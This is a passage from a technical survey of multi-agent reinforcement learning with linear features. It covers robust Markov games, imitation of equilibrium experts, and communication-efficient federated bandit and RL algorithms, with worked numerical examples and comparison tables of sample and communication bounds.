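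These results still depend somewhat on the number of states, $S$. The bound of Dai and colleagues omits a factor of $\log S$, which is infinite when the state space is continuous. The error bound of Fan and colleagues instead contains the smaller of $d$ and $\log S$.

### Guarding against a changed environment

*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) adds robustness to the own-action model. Each player evaluates an action under the worst law within total variation distance $\sigma_i$ of the average law it faces.

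The first algorithm uses a simulator that can return a next state for any state and joint action, so the players do not have to explore. For each player, it selects at most $d(d+1)/2$ state-action pairs and divides $N$ queries among them so that no squared width exceeds $d/N$. It draws new samples in every no-regret round. Single samples would not be enough, because the worst-case value is not linear in the transition law and so their errors no longer cancel. The algorithm finds a robust coarse correlated equilibrium using on the order of $H^9d^3\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples. This count appears to cover one player's queries, so the total for $n$ players would be $n$ times larger.

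The second algorithm learns online, but it must have access to samples from a worst-case environment for any value function it supplies. This may be possible when engineers train a robot in simulation and can alter the physics. With this access, Gai and Shi do not need the fail state that Zheng and Lin assumed. The players follow the worst-case law for the first $h-1$ steps and the original law at step $h$, because only the original law has to be linear.

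Regret after $t$ rounds is at most of order $H^2dA_{\max}\sqrt t$, but with the theorem's settings, each round uses about $nHt^2$ trajectories. The regret excludes the reward lost in these trajectories.

The table omits constants and logarithms. The last column gives the number of episodes for online play and the number of samples for simulators. It assumes ten players with five actions each, a single state, $H=10$, $d=5$ and $\varepsilon=1$, which is a tenth of the largest possible value.

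| Source | Equilibrium | Access | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | coarse correlated | online | $n^4H^{10}d^4\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $6\times10^{16}$ |
| Cui and colleagues | correlated | online | $n^4H^{10}d^4A_{\max}\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $3\times10^{17}$ |
| Wang and colleagues | coarse correlated | online | $n^2d^4H^6A_{\max}^5\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $2\times10^{14}$ |
| Dai and colleagues | coarse correlated | online | $n^4d^5H^6\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $3\times10^{13}$ |
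| Fan and colleagues | coarse correlated | simulator, visited states | $n^2d^2H^6\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $3\times10^9$ |
| Gai and Shi | robust coarse correlated | simulator, any state | $H^9d^3\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $10^{11}$ |
| Gai and Shi | robust coarse correlated | online, with worst-case sampling | $H^4d^2A_{\max}^2\varepsilon^{-2}$ rounds | $2\times10^{22}$ |

By the same calculation, NQOVI with joint features would need about $10^{26}$ episodes, although it finds a Nash equilibrium. Own-action features remove the exponential growth in the number of players, but the episode counts are still far too large to help plan an experiment.

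Gai and Shi assume the linear equation for every joint policy. The argument of Wang and colleagues then implies that the players' actions can affect transitions in at most $nd$ states, even though Gai and Shi's model allows infinitely many states.

### When the other players stand still

If the other players never change their policies, every observation has the same parameter and the third error term is zero. Player $i$ can pool all its data, however often it changes its own policy, because its features record its own action. The single-agent bounds then apply unchanged.

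Cui and colleagues use this to find Nash equilibria in Markov potential games. In these games, a single potential function changes by exactly as much as a player's own value whenever that player alone changes its policy. The players take turns: all but one stand still while that player learns a best response with a single-agent algorithm. The player with the largest gain then switches to its new policy. The potential lies between 0 and $nH$ and rises by order $\varepsilon$ with each switch, so there are at most order $nH/\varepsilon$ switches. Each requires $n$ best responses at a cost of order $H^6d^4\varepsilon^{-2}$ episodes, which gives

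$$\frac{nH}\varepsilon\cdot n\cdot\frac{H^6d^4}{\varepsilon^2}=n^2H^7d^4\varepsilon^{-3}.$$

In imitation learning, the fixed policy belongs to an expert. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that doesn't know the rewards or the transition law and wants to copy a pair of experts playing a Nash equilibrium. Recordings of the experts may not be enough, because an opponent who deviates can lead the game into states that the experts never visit, where the learner has nothing to copy.

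The learner can avoid this problem if it can ask the experts what they would do in any state it reaches. To copy player 1, it lets the expert play that role and controls player 2 itself. The expert's policy is fixed, so player 2 faces a linear MDP. Linearity is needed only for the experts' policies, which is a much weaker assumption than linearity for a whole class of policies.

Player 2 then runs LSVI-UCB with all rewards set to zero and a slightly larger bonus, $(\beta+1)w$. With no reward to collect, it seeks out directions with large widths. After $K$ episodes, consider the average feature vector that any policy of player 2 could produce at each step. The widths of these vectors, summed over the episode, are at most of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4B^2/K}$, where $B$ limits the size of the unknown parameters. The learner fits player 1's policy to the recorded expert actions by maximum likelihood,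 which contributes a factor of order $\sqrt{dB^2}$ to the error. It then swaps the roles to copy player 2. The most that either player could gain by deviating is at most of order

$$H\cdot\sqrt{\frac{d^3H^4B^2}K}\cdot\sqrt{dB^2}=\frac{d^2H^3B^2}{\sqrt K}.$$

This falls to $\varepsilon$ after $K=d^4H^6B^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or $d^4H^7B^4/\varepsilon^2$ expert queries.

A learner that has only recordings needs on the order of $H^5C^2dB^2\varepsilon^{-2}$ of them. The coefficient $C$ is the largest width of the average features that a deviating player could produce, measured relative to the experts' average covariance matrix. If all features equal the same constant, $C$ is 1, but such features can describe only games in which the next state does not depend on the current state or action. If a deviation leads in a direction that the recordings do not cover, $C$ can be infinite. An earlier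 lower bound for tabular games shows that learners without access to the experts cannot avoid the dependence on $C$.

Viano and colleagues tested both approaches in a 72-state game in which two agents race on a 3 by 3 grid. Imitation from recordings failed with 288 one-hot features and with 80 features that described relative positions, but succeeded with 262 features from a linear neural network. The learner that could query the experts succeeded with both the one-hot and the relative features, and learned faster with the smaller set.

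For larger games, the last layer of a neural network supplies the features. These features change during training, and the learner recomputes its bonuses from all past data as they do. The lemma can fail in this case. In Connect4, this method won 81% of games against a solver with moderate noise, compared with 21% for imitation from recordings. Against an approximate best response, the win rates were 21% and 0%. Since the first player can force a win in Connect4, even the better policy was easy to exploit.

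## Cooperating agents that pool their data

A player's old data mislead it when the other players change their policies. This problem disappears if each agent acts in its own copy of the environment. Suppose 16 owners each have an identical machine. No owner affects another's machine, so all their observations follow the same law, and each owner can learn from the others' data. Let $M$ be the number of agents, and let $K$ and $T = KH$ now count the episodes and steps of each agent, so the group takes $MT$ steps. (Some papers count the group's total instead.)

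### Ridge statistics add

Let $G_m$ be agent $m$'s sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ and $b_m$ its sum of $\phi$ times the target. The ridge estimate from everyone's data is

$$\hat\theta = \Big(\lambda I+\sum_{m=1}^M G_m\Big)^{-1}\sum_{m=1}^M b_m ,$$

which is exactly what a single agent would have computed from all the data. The penalty enters only once, so the agents should send $G_m$ without $\lambda I$.

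Suppose $\lambda = 1$. One owner has repaired a good machine four times, with targets summing to 3.5, and another has run a broken machine three times, with targets summing to 0.5. Pooling their data gives $\Lambda$ with 5 and 4 on its diagonal and the estimate $(0.7, 0.125)$, as in the earlier example with one owner. Neither owner has tried running a good machine. The width for doing so is 0.55 with the first owner's data alone, 0.56 with the second's alone and 0.34 with the pooled data.

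Since $G_m$ is symmetric, a message contains $d(d+1)/2+d$ numbers (65 for $d=10$), regardless of how many observations it summarises. In a linear MDP, $b_m$ becomes outdated whenever the value function changes, but in a linear mixture model the old sums remain valid.

### From $M\sqrt T$ to $\sqrt{MT}$

In a linear bandit, regret is at most about $2\beta$ times the sum of the widths. For unit vectors and $\lambda=1$, the elliptical potential lemma bounds one agent's sum over $T$ rounds by $\sqrt{2dT\log(1+T/d)}$. If $M$ agents never communicate, their widths add up to at most

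$$M\sqrt{2dT\log(1+T/d)} .$$

If they share every observation at once, all $MT$ vectors enter the same matrix, and the bound becomes

$$\sqrt{2dMT\log(1+MT/d)} .$$

Sharing thus reduces the total from order $M\sqrt T$ to order $\sqrt{MT}$, a factor of 4 when $M=16$. With $d=10$ and $T=10{,}000$, the bounds are about 18,800 without sharing and 5,600 with it. Their ratio is 3.4 rather than 4 because the logarithmic term is larger for the shared matrix.

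Agents that act at the same moment cannot use each other's current observations. This is the same problem as keeping the matrix fixed during an episode, with the number of agents $M$ in place of the episode length $H$. For $M=16$ and $d=10$, the squared widths of the 16 simultaneous actions sum to more than 1 in at most 91 rounds, however long the agents run.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributed Bandit Learning* that no protocol can achieve regret of lower order than $d\sqrt{MT}$, because a single agent could simulate all $M$ agents in $MT$ rounds. By their count, instant sharing requires transmitting on the order of $M^2dT$ numbers, about 26 million in this example.

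### Sending data only when they matter

Most of these messages are unnecessary, because one more observation in a familiar direction hardly changes the estimate. He, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple and Provably Efficient Algorithm for Asynchronous Federated Contextual Linear Bandits*, ration communication with a determinant test. In their algorithm FedLinUCB, a server stores the sums that agents have uploaded. Agent $m$ acts on the matrix $\Lambda_m$ from its last download and collects its new data in $G_m$. It contacts the server only when

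$$\det(\Lambda_m+G_m) > (1+\alpha)\det\Lambda_m .$$

It then uploads its sums and downloads the current totals. The other agents carry on undisturbed and may even be offline.

To count the uploads, divide the run into epochs, starting a new one each time the determinant of the server's matrix has doubled. Each agent's first upload in an epoch adds up to $M$ uploads. By its next upload, the agent has downloaded a matrix that contains everything the server had at the start of the epoch. The new data raise the determinant of that matrix by more than $\alpha$ times the determinant at the start, and they raise the server's determinant by at least as much. The server's determinant can only double within an epoch, so there are at most $1/\alpha$ such uploads. Multiplying by the number of epochs bounds the total by about

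$$\Big(M+\frac1\alpha\Big)\frac d{\log2}\log\Big(1+\frac{MTL^2}{d\lambda}\Big).$$

(The theorem in the paper multiplies by $\log2$ where it should divide.) With $\alpha=1/M^2$, this is of order $dM^2$ up to the logarithm.

### The loss from stale estimates

By the same eigenvalue argument as for the determinant-doubling rule, the unsent data of an agent $j$ that has not triggered an upload satisfy $G_j\preceq\alpha\Lambda_j\preceq\alpha\Lambda$, where $\Lambda$ is the server's matrix. Summing over the agents gives

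$$\Lambda_{\text{all}} \preceq (1+M\alpha)\,\Lambda ,$$

where $\Lambda_{\text{all}}$ includes every observation anyone has made. An agent that has just downloaded $\Lambda$ thus has widths at most $\sqrt{1+M\alpha}$ times those it would have with all the data. For $M=16$ and $\alpha=1/256$, they are at most 3% larger.

An agent's matrix becomes more outdated as other agents upload data. Until the agent next communicates, its actions depend only on its last download and don't affect any other agent's matrix. He et al. therefore reorder the rounds in their analysis, moving these actions to just after the download. The reordering doesn't change any of the widths, and the elliptical potential lemma holds for vectors in any order.

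The round that triggers an upload cannot move, because the upload changes what other agents download. An observation of width $w$ multiplies the determinant of $\Lambda_m$ by $1+w^2$, so it triggers an upload whenever $w^2>\alpha$. If $\alpha\le1$, every width above the lemma's cap of 1 therefore occurs in an upload round.

He et al. handle these rounds with a second set of epochs, based on doublings of $\det\Lambda_{\text{all}}$. For each agent's first upload in an epoch, they bound the loss by its maximum, $2SL$. At later uploads, the agent has a matrix from the same epoch, so its squared width is at most $2(1+M\alpha)$ times the squared width under $\Lambda_{\text{all}}$ with the new vector included. Widths that include the new vector are always below 1, so they need no cap. With $M=16$, $d=10$, $T=10{,}000$, unit vectors and $\lambda=1$, they use the maximum loss in at most 2,240 of the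 160,000 rounds.

Selective uploading can also bias the pooled estimate. In an example from the paper, an action gives a reward of 1 or $-1$ with equal probability. Each agent tries it once, tries it again only if the first reward was 1, and uploads only after two tries. The uploaded rewards average 0.5, although the true mean is 0. The self-normalised bound doesn't apply to the server's data, because the noise in an observation can affect whether the agent uploads it.

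It does apply to the noise in everyone's data together, and to each agent's unsent noise. The uploaded noise is the difference between the two:

$$z_{\text{sent}} = z_{\text{all}}-\sum_{m=1}^M z_{m,\text{unsent}} .$$

Converting each term to the server's norm multiplies the confidence radius by about $\sqrt{1+M\alpha}+M\sqrt{2\alpha}$, so $\alpha$ has to be as small as $1/M^2$. The table continues the example with 16 agents. Its last column gives the regret bound relative to instant sharing, omitting logarithms and the rounds with maximum loss.

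| $\alpha$ | Uploads, at most | Factor in the radius | Factor in the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 38,000 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 1/16 | 4,500 | 7.1 | 14 |
| 1 | 2,400 | 27 | 156 |

For 16 agents that never communicate, the factor is $\sqrt{16}=4$, and the guarantee for 16 agents that do communicate is barely better, even at $\alpha=1/256$. With 100 agents and $\alpha=1/M^2$, the factor is 3.4, compared with 10 without communication.

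### Synchronising everyone at once

Wang and colleagues assume that all agents act in every round and exchange data together. In their algorithm DisLinUCB, an agent calls for an exchange when $n\Delta > D$, where $n$ is the number of rounds since the last exchange, $\Delta$ is the growth in the agent's log-determinant over those rounds, and $D$ is a threshold. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the lemma bound the sum of the agent's widths over these rounds by $\sqrt{2n\Delta}$. Before an exchange, the sum is therefore at most $\sqrt{2D}$, regardless of $n$.

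If the pooled determinant at most doubles between two exchanges, the widths are off by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$ and the single-agent argument applies. The determinant can more than double in only about $d\log(MT)$ of the intervals between exchanges, and each such interval adds at most order $\beta M\sqrt D$ to the regret. Choosing $D$ of order $T/(dM)$, up to a logarithm, keeps both parts of the regret at order $d\sqrt{MT}$ with only about $d\sqrt M$ exchanges.

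If the set of available actions never changes, the agents can instead eliminate poor actions in phases. Wang and colleagues' algorithm DELB does this and transmits only on the order of $Md$ numbers, up to logarithmic factors. *Distributed Linear Bandits under Communication Constraints* (2022) describes an algorithm whose regret and communication are both of optimal order.

Agents must communicate to some extent to benefit from cooperating. He et al. prove that with fewer than order $M/\log T$ messages, regret can be of order $dM\sqrt T$, which is no better than for isolated agents.

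### Cooperative reinforcement learning

In *Provably Efficient Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Dubey and Pentland (2021) extended LSVI-UCB to $M$ agents, each acting in its own copy of a linear MDP. Their algorithm, Coop-LSVI, synchronises all the agents using a rule like DisLinUCB's. Its total regret is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3MT}$, which is what one agent would have after $MT$ steps. They state that communication is of order $dHM^3$, but their lemma gives at most $2dHM+4H$ joint exchanges, which is 3,240 when $M=16$ and $d=H=10$.

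Min, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need to synchronise by using FedLinUCB's test. Each step of the episode has its own matrix, and any of the $H$ matrices can trigger an upload. With $\alpha=1/M^2$, regret is of the same order and the agents contact the server on the order of $dHM^2$ times. A smaller $\alpha$ increases communication, although the paper describes it as having the opposite effect. Min and colleagues also suggest a version of UCRL-VTR for linear mixtures that applies the test to the expected-value features.

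With fewer than $dM/11{,}400$ expected communications, regret can provably be of order $HM\sqrt{dK}$, which grows linearly with $M$, as it does when agents don't communicate. For $d=10$ and $M=16$, the threshold is only 0.014 communications, so the result is informative only for much larger problems.

In both algorithms, the agents upload their transitions so that every agent can recompute the targets when the value function changes. The number of exchanges grows only logarithmically with $K$, but the amount of data grows linearly with $K$. Hospitals that want to learn a treatment policy together may also be unable to share patient records.

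Liang, Zhang and Xue (2026), in *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, keep the transitions with the agents. Their algorithm Fed-LSVI synchronises backwards through the episode. At step $h$, each agent uses the newest value function for step $h+1$ to recompute

$$b_{m,h}=\sum\phi\,\big(r+V_{h+1}(s')\big)$$

over its whole history, and sends this sum along with its new covariance data. The server solves the regression and returns the result, from which every agent computes $V_h$. Then they move on to step $h-1$. If the agents sent the sums for all steps at once, the targets would contain outdated values.

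Regret is again of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3MT}$, and the number of synchronisations is at most

$$1+2Md+\frac{dH}{\log2}\log\Big(1+\frac{MK}d\Big)$$

for $K\ge Md$. With $M=16$, $d=H=10$ and $K=10{,}000$, this is 1,717. Each one transmits order $MHd^2=16{,}000$ numbers, for a total of about 27 million, while the raw data consist of only 1.6 million transitions. Counting one number per transition and ignoring constants, sending sums becomes cheaper only after about 216,000 episodes per agent.

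The bounds below omit constants and logarithms. For bandits, $T$ is the number of rounds per agent.

| Algorithm | Problem | Agents communicate | Total regret | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisLinUCB | linear bandit | together | $d\sqrt{MT}$ | $M^{3/2}d^3$ numbers |
| FedLinUCB | linear bandit | separately | $d\sqrt{MT}$ | $dM^2$ messages |
| Coop-LSVI | linear MDP | together | $\sqrt{d^3H^3MT}$ | $dHM$ exchanges of transitions |
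| Min and colleagues | linear MDP | separately | $\sqrt{d^3H^3MT}$ | $dHM^2$ exchanges of transitions |
| Fed-LSVI | linear MDP | together | $\sqrt{d^3H^3MT}$ | $M^2d^3H+Md^3H^2$ numbers |

### When the environments differ

Suppose an action is worth 0.55 to fifteen agents but 0.45 to the sixteenth, and a second action is worth 0.5 to everyone. If all agents have tried the first action equally often, the pooled estimate for it approaches 0.544. The sixteenth agent then chooses the first action and loses 0.05 each time. If it used only its own data, it would eventually learn that the second action is better.

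Liang and colleagues allow each agent's transition law and rewards to differ from a common linear model by up to $\zeta$. As with a single misspecified model, the agents need a larger radius, and their total regret gains a term of order $\zeta dHMT$. Pooling data reduces the error from noise but not the error from these differences.

If each agent's own environment is exactly linear, an isolated agent avoids the extra term. Comparing the two bounds without constants and logarithms, pooling is better only while

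$$\zeta < \sqrt{\frac dK}\,\Big(1-\frac1{\sqrt M}\Big).$$

For $M=16$, $d=10$ and $\zeta=0.01$, this holds up to about 56,000 episodes per agent. After that, the bound is better for an agent that relies on its own data.

Dubey and Pentland also consider larger differences between the agents' environments, provided that $k$ known numbers $\kappa(m)$ describe each agent's environment. They append these numbers to $\phi$ and run one regression with $d+k$ features. Regret is then at most of order $(d+k)^{3/2}H^2\sqrt{MK}$. For $M=16$ and $d=10$, this bound improves on the one for isolated agents if $k$ is at most 15.

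The added term $\kappa(m)^\top\nu_h$ in the transition law does not depend on the state or action. At each step it shifts all of an agent's action values by the same amount, so the same policy is optimal for every agent. The model therefore cannot describe the sixteenth agent above. Features that combine $\kappa(m)$ with $\phi$ could describe it, but there may be up to $dk$ of them.

### When the agents share one environment

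If the agents affect one another's transitions, observations described by features of a single agent's action no longer share one parameter. Dubey and Pentland avoid this by letting every agent observe the full state and the joint action, and by using joint features. The agents have different rewards, so the aim is to find Pareto-optimal policies, under which no agent could gain without another losing. In each episode, the algorithm draws random weights for the agents' rewards and runs optimistic value iteration on the weighted sum.

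Its regret, averaged over the weights, is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ and does not improve with the number of agents. Sixteen agents in one environment produce a single joint transition per step, rather than the sixteen transitions they would produce in separate copies.
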